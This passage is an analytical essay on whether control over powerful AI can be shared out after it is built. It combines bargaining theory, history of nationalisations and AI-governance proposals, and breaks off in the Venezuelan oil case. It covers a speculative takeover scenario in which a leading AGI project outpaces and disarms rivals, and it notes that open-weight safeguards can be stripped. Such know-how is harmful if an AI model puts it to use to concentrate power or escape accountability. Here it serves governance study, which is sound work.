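# Can control over powerful AI be redistributed after it has been built?

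## What control over AI consists of and what "capture it later" assumes

Control over an AI system is the practical ability to decide what its developers train it to do, who may use it and for what. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, hold most of that control over today's most capable systems. Under many plans for advanced AI, a few companies or one state would build the technology first, and governments or the public would claim a share of control afterwards. Late redistribution means moving control to others once a system exists and works. The "capture it later" assumption is the belief that this will still be possible then.

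Suppose that two years from now a government concludes that one company's AI has become too powerful for private hands, and the legislature passes a law transferring the company to the state. Officials can register the state as the company's owner the next morning, but it is much less clear that they would then control the AI. The engineers may resign, copies of the model may be in data centres abroad, and the company's lawyers may already have asked a court to suspend the law.

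The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for such a seizure in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* in October 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that a government project might be the better way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He added that this did not seem likely on the current path, according to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*.

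### Five things that can move separately

The officials in this example could want any of five things, and a law that transfers one might not transfer the other four.

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, describes them as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Copying the file leaves the original intact, so a state can obtain the model without depriving anyone else of it.

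Compute consists of specialised chips and the data centres and electricity they need. Developers use it to train models and to run trained models (inference). Compute is bulky and visible, and two parties cannot use the same chip for different work at the same time.

Control also depends on staff. Much of what they know about training a model is tacit knowledge, such as habits, judgement and memories of past failures, which nobody has written down and which does not transfer with legal title. The most important group may be small. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, puts the core research team of a future national AI project at a few hundred people. Their departure need not stop a model that already runs, but it could stop the next one, and existing models become outdated because data and systems age, as *AI Narrative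 Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) points out.

Legal ownership brings dividends, sale proceeds and, with some shares, votes. It is separate from authority over the model's behaviour and its users, which includes choosing the constitution or specification (the document that sets out how the model should act) and deciding which customers get access. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects the governing board of whichever project first builds AGI to hold this authority by default, including the power to change the document later.

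A contract from early 2026 shows how control over AI can be divided. OpenAI agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". According to Kahn, the company kept the right to build filters that refuse requests crossing its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The military thus gained use of the models, while the company kept ownership and part of the authority over their behaviour. The extent of that authority was disputed from the start, and an OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, publicly called the extra restrictions "window dressing". Computing hardware and the models that run on it can also have different owners. Fortune reported in May 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was renting a data centre from Elon Musk, a competitor. A landlord in that position can end the lease but does not gain ownership of the model by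 owning the data centre.

A government can also exercise authority over an AI company before owning a stake in it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* describes talks about a shareholding worth roughly $42.6 billion, days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model.

### A share of the income and a share of the control

Public debate about sharing AI mostly concerns money. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes at length OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. As described there, the fund would give citizens a stake in growth but no say in what OpenAI trains. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would also create a fund and pay a dividend, but it attempts to move control as well.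 According to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a public commission would hold half the stock of the largest AI companies and use its voting shares to block harmful decisions.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals into five levels by how much control they give citizens over the capital that would produce most income once machines do most of the work.

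| Arrangement | What citizens receive | What they can do about the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Vote for politicians who tax and regulate firms in their territory |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from capital the state owns | Act through the state, which votes as a shareholder wherever the firm moves |
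| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets of their own | Vote their own shares and collect dividends without the state in between |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment of their own, fitted with a control device | Direct the equipment, shut it down or destroy it |

Trammell and Ho concede that the top rung sounds cartoonish, and warn of immense risks in fitting critical infrastructure with such devices. They include it to make a point about bargaining power. After the Industrial Revolution, employers and states needed literate workers who lived close together in cities, and these workers could strike. If robots do the work, a strike disrupts nothing. An owner who can switch off a machine regains some of the leverage that workers once had through striking.

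On this argument, basic income depends on the continued goodwill of people who no longer need the recipients. Trammell and Ho also give the counterargument that rich countries already support the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour has little market value, and that such transfers need not end. This has some force for income. But pensioners vote in states that still draw much of their revenue from working people, so their example cannot show how a state would behave once it no longer needed workers. The example is even less relevant to control, since a pension gives its recipient no say over a company.

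The ladder is an imperfect measure of control over AI. Trammell and Ho note that control has more than one dimension, and that a democratic wealth fund that uses its votes aggressively could give citizens more influence than millions of scattered private shareholdings. They are also writing about capital in general, and a citizen with one voting share in a frontier developer has far less influence over its model than the people who write the model's specification. The upper rungs also require preparation, because someone has to install a switch before the owner needs it. Trammell and Ho write that the technical options for distributing control will grow, but that people can use them only until the politically feasible options start to shrink.

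### Who would receive it

A single state is the usual candidate to capture control later, because it has courts, police and an army. Forethought argues that a government starts with far more hard power than any company within its borders, can monitor the company's work and can take it over by force if it grows too strong. Once the state runs the project itself, the only remaining check is pressure from other countries, which might threaten war or withhold the parts needed to make chips in order to get the model weights.

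Moving control to a state may therefore concentrate it further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines a US-led allied partnership that would have first claim on the most advanced chips and run most of the largest training runs. The paper lists better security and a calmer race as benefits, and a reduction from perhaps four leading projects to perhaps one as a drawback. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that such centralisation is probably harmful on balance for this reason.

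Several states could hold control jointly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes, under an interim agreement that members must renegotiate after a set number of years. It cites Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, as a precedent. If one member became autocratic, the others could resist it. But the interim agreement is also a plan for late redistribution, because a coalition that may by then dominate the world would have to renegotiate its own power.

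Rival firms could also receive control, if a court splits a developer or orders it to license its technology. That would increase the number of holders but leave control in private hands. Citizens could receive it as owners, through the upper rungs of the ladder. A developer could also publish the weights, or a government could order it to, and anyone with enough chips could then run the model. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), this is one of the main routes to AI capacity for poorer countries that cannot afford to train their own systems. The same paper stresses that anyone who can download the weights can also strip out the safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall weights after release. Publication also gives the public only one finished model, without the staff or compute that will produce its successor.

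### Who counts on a late transfer

An early OpenAI statement quoted in *AI Narrative Breakdown* comes close to stating the assumption. According to the statement, the "Open" in the name meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", and keeping the science private was acceptable. The "fruits" here are income and use, while control stays with the builder.

Under most plans for a basic income, the state also waits until AI has displaced workers, then taxes the winners and pays everyone else. GovAI's *The Windfall Clause* proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, but they would pay only after making those profits. By then, a firm will have both the power and the motive to break its word. Some economic remedies come later still. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) quotes the economist Philip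 Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as calling a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme" once labour's share of income has vanished. Governments would have to agree on such a tax across borders and impose it on owners richer than any before them.

Others expect the state to step in near the end. Aschenbrenner forecast in a 2024 essay that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably through defence contracts and a "voluntary" merger of the leading companies, a form of soft nationalisation. The essay's main precedents are the response to Covid in 2020, when Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks of widespread complacency, and the Manhattan Project, which began at full scale only in December 1941 after two years of official dithering. Both show that a state can mobilise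 late and on a large scale, but neither required it to take a finished technology from owners who wanted to keep it, which is the harder part of the forecast. The deadline has not yet passed, but according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essay's predictions, the companies had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars by 21 May 2026, although most of the technical forecasts were on course.

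The most direct case against waiting is *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, by Saffron Huang of Anthropic and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the institute behind the Windfall Clause. They argue that the conditions that make redistribution necessary also make it unlikely. Employers who no longer need a large workforce have less reason to compromise with workers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, and paying benefits to everyone else, depends less on its citizens, which Huang and Manning sum up as "no representation without taxation". The political will to pass a large basic income may arrive only after labour markets collapse, when the recipients have the least power to secure adequate payments.

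Huang and Manning's alternative is predistribution, or spreading productive assets before inequality arises. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who favoured a "property-owning democracy" with wide ownership of capital and skills over a welfare state that leaves wealth concentrated and compensates the losers. They propose training people to use AI, guaranteeing citizens and organisations an allocation of compute, and creating public funds that hold shares in AI companies. A trucking company might hand over equity in return for permission to run driverless fleets, so that displaced drivers would own part of the business. As evidence that such policies work, they cite the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, housing and business loans, and Norway, which asserted its rights over North Sea oil at the start and now taxes it at 78%.

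The mechanism is plausible, but the essay gives little historical evidence for it. Huang and Manning say the Medici and the robber barons rewrote the rules once they had power, but don't ask how often states later succeeded against such people. Norway's oil is a limited precedent because it lay under the country's own seabed and could not leave. Several of the essay's remedies also fall short of the problem it describes. An AI bond or a fund's dividend gives a citizen an asset but no influence over what a developer trains its models to do. The argument is strongest on timing, because a stake that people already hold is easier to defend than one they have yet to win.

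### Four tests for a late transfer

Whether the government in the opening example succeeds depends on four questions. It needs a favourable answer to each.

1. Can it find the asset and take it? A data centre has an address, whereas copies of the weights may be anywhere and know-how sits in people's heads.
2. Can it overcome resistance? The company may have lawyers, political allies, foreign protectors and, in time, highly capable AI systems of its own.
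3. Will the asset still work afterwards? A seized model that nobody can update, or a laboratory without its researchers, may lose its value within months.
4. Will anyone with the power to act want to do so in time? Officials may not see the danger, may profit from the existing arrangement, or may want the control for themselves.

Some of the evidence on these questions comes from past transfers of control: nationalised industries, broken-up companies, compulsory patent licences and reallocated radio spectrum. The rest is about AI itself and includes developers' promises, governments' dealings with developers, measurements of how models and chips have spread, and forecasts of how much time is left.

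## Theory: does waiting strengthen or weaken those who want a share

Social scientists have two well-developed accounts of how bargaining power shifts after someone builds a valuable asset, and they disagree about whether waiting helps those who want a share. Research on foreign investment suggests that a state gains by waiting, because a company that has sunk its money into a mine can no longer threaten to build it elsewhere. Research on democratisation suggests that outsiders lose by waiting, because people who hold power share it only while someone can threaten them, and such threats fade over time.

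### Why a state can gain by waiting

The economist Raymond Vernon set out the first account, the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). It concerns a foreign company and the government of a country where the company might invest.

Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and 20 to run, and earns 200. Before construction, the company can walk away, so the government must leave it at least 120 to cover both costs and can take at most 80. After construction, the company can't get the 100 back by leaving, so it will keep the mine open as long as it recovers the running cost of 20. The government can then demand up to 180.

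*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes other forces that strengthen the host government's position after a foreign firm has invested. Local firms learn the business and could replace the foreign firm, and large profits sent abroad make the original terms look like a bad deal. Scholars used the obsolescing bargain model to explain the oil and mining nationalisations of the 1970s.

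Investors can foresee this, and a company that expects to lose 180 will not build the mine. A government that uses all its new power may therefore get no second mine. Similarly, a state that takes one AI model from its builders should expect less private investment in the next.

The calculation also changes if the asset depends on people. Suppose a laboratory has the same costs and earnings as the mine, but its staff resign when the state seizes it and earnings fall to 60. After running costs, the seizure yields 40, half of what the government could have obtained by agreement before construction. The government would do better to leave the staff in place and tax the laboratory, which would raise money but not transfer control.

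If the owner can move the asset abroad, a government can gain no more by waiting than the cost of moving it. Suppose it costs 30 to move the asset to a country that takes nothing. Before construction, the owner can build there instead, so the first government can take nothing. After construction, that government can take up to 30, because the owner would move the asset if the government demanded more. Moving a file of model weights costs close to nothing, provided the owner has chips abroad to run it on.

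| Asset (invented figures) | Most the state can get before construction | Most it can get afterwards | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine with no alternative site | 80 | 180 | +100 |
| Laboratory that loses its staff when seized | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| Asset that can move abroad for 30 | 0 | 30 | +30 |

Studies of real companies fit this pattern. Eden and colleagues report that the model performed much worse when researchers applied it to manufacturing instead of mining. Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that manufacturers, particularly in high-technology sectors, kept their ownership shares over time. Their investments were smaller and easier to move, and host countries found their know-how hard to copy. Even oil companies could sometimes resist host governments. They defeated Canada's National Energy Program by moving drilling rigs out of the country, cancelling new investment and enlisting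 the US government.

In Mexico's car industry, the government lost bargaining power over time instead of gaining it. It was strongest when foreign manufacturers first wanted access to its market. The manufacturers' position improved once they had built ties with local suppliers and customers, and the government was waiting for the further technology they had promised.

A frontier developer resembles each of these in some way. Its data centres are like the mine, and a government that can cut off their electricity has leverage over them. Its research staff are like the laboratory, and its weights are like the movable asset. The developer is also like the Mexican car makers, because it replaces its best model every few months and a government that wants the next one has a reason to stay on good terms. Vernon's argument therefore supports waiting mainly where the aim is to control compute.

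### What waiting teaches, and what it costs

Waiting also brings information. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, describes one future in which a few state-backed AI companies absorb much of the world economy, and another in which advanced AI is cheap to build and run anywhere. In an essay dated 29 January 2025, Carvalho judged that the second future had become markedly more likely since 20 January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model openly. A government that had spent 2024 preparing to take over AI as a natural monopoly would have had to reconsider whether AI was one.

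Forethought similarly argues that designing a permanent government for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it much better after more thought and with the AI's help. It therefore wants any early arrangement to be explicitly temporary.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the drawback in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology's course because few depend on it, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, firms, jobs and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Scholars call this Collingridge's dilemma.

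Vernon expects control to become easier with time because the owner has already sunk money, while Collingridge expects it to become harder because other people have arranged so much around the technology. The two views seem contradictory only because they count different parties' commitments. In Mexico both sides had commitments, and the government's mattered more.

Carvalho expects AI to create commitments of the second kind. A business that has dismissed much of its workforce and rebuilt its operations around one company's AI cannot easily go back. The AI company can then raise its prices and take most of the gains, which economists call the hold-up problem. Carvalho adds that if whole countries relied on the AI sector, it could cut off their access, with an effect equivalent to a national strike. In Vernon's story the mining company is vulnerable once it has built the mine, but here the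 AI company's customers would be vulnerable, and possibly the state itself.

### The commitment problem

The argument against waiting begins with the people who hold control. Suppose that challengers have a probability p of taking it from them, whether by law, strike or force, and that the holders would lose L if this happened. Refusing to share then costs the holders p × L on average, so that is the most they will give up to avoid a contest. (If the contest would itself do damage, they might add something to avoid that too.)

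If L is 100, the holders will concede up to 50 when p is 0.5, but only up to 5 when p has fallen to 0.05.

The fall in p matters most for promises. While p is still 0.5, the holders can offer to hand over 50 in ten years, and they may mean it. But if p is 0.05 by then, they will lose 50 if they keep the promise and an expected 5 if they break it. Challengers who see this coming should treat the promise as worth about 5, so they need to receive something now that the holders cannot easily take back.

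Economists call this a commitment problem. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson used it to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them. The formula p × L simplifies the idea and is not theirs. In their model, a revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the country's assets, and the threat of one comes and goes.

When the poor threaten revolution, the elite can prevent it by taxing itself and paying them, or by giving them the vote. The payments stop as soon as the threat passes. If threats are frequent, the poor accept the money because they can expect the payments to resume soon. If threats are rare, they expect one good year followed by many bad ones, and only the vote will satisfy them, because it lets them set the taxes in every later year.

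This leads to the odd prediction that a well-organised working class may be offered less power. Acemoglu and Robinson think Germany supports it. In the late nineteenth century it had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, and its rulers responded with a welfare state while keeping political control until the collapse of 1918–19. Britain had no strong socialist party, but it extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 after periods of unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first of these reforms, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

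Acemoglu and Robinson also test rival explanations for why elites extended the vote. Britain's 1867 reform increased the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, where Conservative support lay, and the Conservatives lost the next election. This counts against the view that they widened the vote to win elections. Enlightenment ideas do not easily explain why reform came so much later in Sweden and Germany than in Britain and France. Changing values do seem to explain why British women gained the vote. That reform had no major consequences for redistribution from rich to poor, so elites may share power out of conviction when they have little to lose.

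The evidence is limited mainly to four European countries and to historians' judgements about motive, and Acemoglu and Robinson describe the American record as more mixed. Their model also assumes that nobody can withdraw the vote once the elite has granted it. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, according to their own account, but new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, a year before Louis Napoleon's coup.

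Even so, for AI the theory implies that people whose bargaining power is strong now but likely to fade should ask for control, such as voting shares or a veto, ahead of income. Germany's workers could settle for income because they would be able to threaten again.

### Why a buy-out may fail too

If holders will not give up control under threat, challengers might offer to pay for it. Such a deal can fail even when both sides would gain, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) shows in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson.

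Invented figures can illustrate its model. One person in ten belongs to the elite. Everyone owns an asset that earns 100 in the open economy or 80 in the informal economy, where the elite can seize only half of what ordinary people earn. Ordinary people know that the elite would tax away everything they earned in the open economy, so they work informally and keep 40 each. Each member of the elite gets 460, which is 100 from their own asset plus 40 from each of nine ordinary people.

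Under democracy nobody would need to hide assets, and everyone would earn 100. Nine ordinary people could pay one member of the elite enough to restore that person's income to 460 and still have 60 each, 50% more than before. But the deal fails because a majority in power has no reason to keep paying a former elite. An elite that stayed in power and promised low taxes would also have no reason to keep them low once people had stopped hiding their assets.

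A government that wants a developer to hand over control peacefully faces the same difficulty. It can promise the owners a permanent share of the profits or a permanent board seat, but they have to consider whether it will keep that promise once they no longer control the AI.

In the model, the prospect of damage also protects the elite. With these figures, ordinary people gain from a revolution only if more than 40% of the assets survive. If a revolution would destroy 70%, they would end up with 30 each, less than the 40 they already have, so they do not revolt and the elite concedes nothing. A laboratory whose staff would resign after a seizure has the same protection, even against a government that is certain to win.

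### How AI could reduce the threat

The commitment problem gets worse if p falls, and several writers argue that AI will lower p. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives two reasons why states and large companies look after ordinary people. People generate taxes or profits, and they can use votes or credible threats to affect whether the powerful stay in power. AI that replaces workers removes the first reason and may weaken the second.

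Drago and Laine draw a comparison with rentier states, which live on oil or minerals and depend little on taxing their citizens. They suggest watching where a government's revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. On their account, a rich democracy that relied on taxes from AI companies nearly as much as Saudi Arabia relies on oil would be well into the curse.

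But rentier states do not all treat their people alike. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare according to the threats they see to their rule, which is close to the reasoning behind p × L. However, Oman's sultan kept control while sharing the income, so even Oman is not a precedent for redistributing control.

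Norway, the exception that Drago and Laine discuss at most length, was a stable democracy with a competent bureaucracy before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. This is some evidence for putting institutions in place early, although countries that were already democratic may differ in many other ways.

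*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their leverage over the state as it comes to need them less. Governments now need taxpayers, officials who apply the law with some discretion, and soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people. If AI did this work, a government could lose the support of most of the population and still function, and better surveillance might let it stop protests before they grew.

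How far AI can already replace staff and soldiers is an empirical question. Carvalho applies Acemoglu and Robinson's argument directly to AI and concludes that AI "could vastly reduce the threat of revolt", but presents the whole scenario as a tail risk.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in these scenarios all make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce movements, conflicts and reversals. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The prospect of very powerful AI could therefore set off a political upheaval before the technology arrives.

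If Jedlička is right, p may rise sharply before it falls. This weakens the case for a smooth decline, but the paper does not estimate how likely such a rise is or who would win, so it cannot show that outsiders would keep their leverage. It also gives little reason to wait, because a public that mobilises in anticipation has its best chance of success before the system exists.

### Pensioners and control

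In Trammell and Ho's counterexample, rich countries go on supporting pensioners. Trammell and Ho point out that when one rich citizen cheats on taxes, the others in effect organise against the cheat, because their taxes pay for the courts that collect the money. Each of them pays partly because the rest would punish a refusal. This arrangement doesn't require the recipients to be useful, so in principle it could last indefinitely.

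They also say that the arrangement is a game among the wealthy, and that a shock or a renegotiation between the players could end the transfers. By the same logic, one could rely on rich owners of robots to keep each other giving to charity, but they know of nobody who proposes this.

For income, growth makes the reply stronger than the earlier calculation suggests. Suppose p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, but AI also makes the holders a hundred times richer, so that L rises from 100 to 10,000. They would then concede up to 500, ten times as much as before, so ordinary people could become much better off even after losing most of their leverage.

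Control does not grow this way. A shareholder with five per cent of a company's votes still has five per cent when the company is worth a hundred times more, and still loses every vote against a united majority. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power while their influence over the economy shrinks.

Control is also more dangerous than income for its holders to give away. They can stop paying a pension if circumstances change, but someone who gains a veto over an AI system can use the veto to resist losing it. So the pensioner example gives some reason to expect that people will still receive income after their labour has lost its value, but almost no reason to expect that they will receive control, because the recipients are not players in Trammell and Ho's game.

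### When sharing becomes the leader's choice

In the most extreme case, p falls to zero. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) describes how this could happen. The first project to build AGI chooses the values and rules the AI will follow. If AI then speeds up AI research enough to cause an intelligence explosion, the project soon has systems far more capable than any human and an overwhelming lead over everyone else. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly or disarm other powers without bloodshed, and it could stop rivals from building anything comparable.

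The project might still give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

Forethought presents the note as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications, and calls the list of things such a project could do speculative. It also notes that bottlenecks might slow progress or competitors might catch up. The danger depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much the leading project depends on outside suppliers. Forethought says that nobody yet knows these things and that present evidence cannot rule out the worst combination. Its recommendations address only this danger, and it does not claim that they are right overall.

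Forethought considers a private firm the least likely to reach such a position, because a government can overpower a company on its own territory. This is weaker support for taking control later than it seems, because Forethought expects that a government that stepped in then would set up its project in haste and without other countries, and only those countries could then hold it in check.

The value of p therefore depends on who is trying to take control, and from whom. A government may have an excellent chance of taking control from a company on its own territory, while its citizens and other countries have a poor and shrinking chance of taking it from that government. The claim that control can safely be captured later may be true of the first transfer but false of the second.

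### A rule for when to wait

Together, these arguments imply that waiting makes sense when the value of what a government or public would learn is greater than the expected loss from waiting, which is the chance that a transfer becomes impossible in the meantime multiplied by the loss if it does.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that D is 100 and that a year's delay would prevent mistakes worth 8. The expected loss from waiting is 5 if r is 5% and 20 if r is 20%, so waiting is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. The break-even value of r is 8%.

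Small risks add up over longer delays. A 10% chance each year of losing the opportunity becomes a 41% chance over five years, so a series of one-year postponements can be a bad bet even if each one looks sensible. Information that arrives after the transfer has become impossible adds nothing to V.

Where Vernon's argument holds, as it may for data centres, waiting also improves the state's bargaining position, and that gain should be added to V. Where waiting makes a transfer harder but not impossible, the drop in what the holders would concede counts against waiting. In the earlier illustration that drop was from 50 to 5, so waiting would have been worthwhile only if the information gained was worth more than 45.

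A government can also try to reduce r while it keeps learning, by securing voting shares, inspection rights or a dated agreement before deciding on anything larger. Suppose such a step cut r from 20% to 5% in the example. Waiting would then bring a benefit of 8 and an expected loss of 5, so the government should take the step and wait if the step costs less than 3. Otherwise, it should act at once.

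## Nationalisation: what states took and what they were left with

Governments have taken over working businesses hundreds of times. Scholars have counted these takeovers fairly well but know much less about how the businesses performed afterwards. This matters for AI because a state that seizes a developer needs it to keep working.

The main count covers foreign companies in developing countries. Kobrin (1980), in *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs*, treated forced sales as one of several ways a government can make a foreign subsidiary follow national policy. The subsidiary is a company under local law, but it is also part of a worldwide business that its parent runs as a whole. A state can take only the local company, and much then depends on how far that company can operate without the rest of the business.

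Kobrin's database counts acts of expropriation, each defined as the forced divestment of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. *Expropriation as an attempt to control foreign firms in LDCs* (Kobrin, 1984) covered the years to 1979, and later researchers extended the count to 1985. The extended database has 598 acts across 79 developing countries. Twenty-eight of the more than 300 governments that had held office in those countries carried out 374 of them. The yearly number peaked in 1975 and had fallen to a handful by the early 1980s. Seizures became more common again from the mid-1990s, though never as common as in the 1970s, and mining and oil companies were still the most exposed.

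Nobody knows what all this property was worth. *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), called it virtually impossible to get complete figures even for American investors.

### When governments seize

The best data on nationalisation come from oil. *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) studied nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was high and political institutions were weak. "High" here means relative to the long-term trend, according to VoxEU's summary of the research, *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*. The result on institutions holds whether they are measured by constraints on the executive or by the level of democracy. It also holds within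 a single country over time, so it does not simply reflect differences between countries such as Norway and Libya.

Guriev and his co-authors regard nationalisation as inefficient, but in their model governments still choose it when prices are high. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an oilfield earns 100 a year under a foreign company and the contract gives the state half. If the state ran the field itself, it would run it less well and earn 70, and lawsuits and lost investment would cost it another 30. It gets 50 by keeping the contract and 40 by seizing the field, so it keeps the contract. If the oil price doubles, the state gets 100 from the contract and 110 (140 minus 30) from seizure. It now seizes the field, although the field will earn 60 a year less than it would under the company.

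Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics*, found the same link with price booms in mineral-exporting developing countries and in Australia and Canada. But Duncan found that democratic governments were more likely to expropriate, the opposite of the result for oil. The effect of price therefore looks solid, while the effect of institutions may depend on the industry or on how researchers measure it.

Political turmoil doesn't explain much expropriation. In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor reran an earlier study of fifty developing countries and found that internal war accounted for at most 6.5% of the variation in how much they expropriated between 1968 and 1976. In 35 of the fifty, political violence had fallen since the previous decade. Minor thinks economic trouble, especially unstable export earnings, matters more. But between 1971 and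 2006 governments seized less during outright financial crises, perhaps because they depended on foreign lenders at those times.

High profits have prompted states to seize companies more reliably than unrest has. If an AI developer is still losing money as its models become powerful, officials would lack that motive and may not act in time.

Minor reports that many developing countries found state ownership "seldom permits good performance for a sustained period", which helps to explain why they later privatised so much. This is a general judgement rather than a measurement, and it is hard to test because a government that seizes a mine at the top of a price boom will probably see revenue fall, whoever runs the mine. Individual cases make the causes easier to separate.

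### Three oil companies

The table compares three takeovers in the oil industry with the Dutch intervention in the chipmaker Nexperia. The oil figures are approximate.

| Case | What changed hands | Who could run it | What outsiders did | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1951–53 | Oilfields and a very large refinery | Iranian staff, once the British had left | Boycotted the oil | 650,000 barrels a day in 1950; under 30,000 in 1952 |
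| Saudi Aramco, 1973–80 | The company, in stages | The existing staff | Stayed on as buyers and contractors | 7.5 million barrels a day in 1973; nearly 10 million in 1980 |
| PDVSA, Venezuela, 2003 | Authority over a company the state already owned | The staff who remained after mass dismissals | Little at first; US sanctions much later | 3 million barrels a day before the strike of 2002; 1.5 million in 2018 |
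| Nexperia, from 2025 | The owner's votes, and a power to block decisions | Separate managers in Europe and in China | China stopped exports; the Chinese arm broke away | Revenue of $515 million in an average quarter of 2024; $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, without the Chinese arm |

Iran's parliament voted in March 1951 to nationalise the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, in which the British government held a majority. The British staff left that autumn. Iranian workers could still produce and refine enough for the home market. Exports collapsed less because Iran lacked skill than because Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, the other large oil companies stayed away, and Iran had no tanker fleet of its own. The rest of the world hardly went short of oil, because Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq pumped more.

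In August 1953 a coup backed by the United States and Britain removed Mohammad Mossadegh, the prime minister who had nationalised Iran's oil industry. Under an agreement the next year, Iran remained the industry's formal owner, but a consortium of foreign companies ran it and shared the profits with the state. Anglo-Iranian, soon renamed British Petroleum, held 40% of the consortium.

Saudi Arabia took much longer and met far less resistance. It acquired 25% of Aramco from four American oil companies in 1973, raised its share to 60% the following year and completed the purchase in 1980. The companies sold under pressure, since Iraq and Libya had recently nationalised foreign oil companies outright. But they received payment, went on buying Saudi oil and supplied engineers for a fee, so they had more to gain by helping than by organising a boycott. Output fell steeply in the early 1980s because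 the kingdom cut production to support the price, not because of the takeover.

Aramco's staff hardly noticed the change of ownership. The company had trained Saudi employees for decades, and its first Saudi president took office only in 1984. An American remained chief executive until 1988, fifteen years after the state first bought a stake. If a state took that long to replace the leadership of an AI developer, the developer would go through dozens of generations of models in the meantime.

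Zambia used a similar method for its copper mines. According to Minor, President Kenneth Kaunda invited the foreign owners in August 1969 to sell 51% of their shares to the state. Company officials had discussed a hypothetical scheme like this eight months earlier, and had raised technical questions but did not object to the idea.

The Venezuelan state already owned its oil industry when President Hugo Chávez tried to take control of it. The state had nationalised the industry in 1976 but left the managers in place, and for a quarter of a century its company, PDVSA, largely made its own decisions. In December 2002 PDVSA's managers and many of its workers joined a general strike meant to force Chávez from office, and oil production almost stopped. Chávez stayed in power, and the government dismissed some 18,000 employees, close to half of the workforce.

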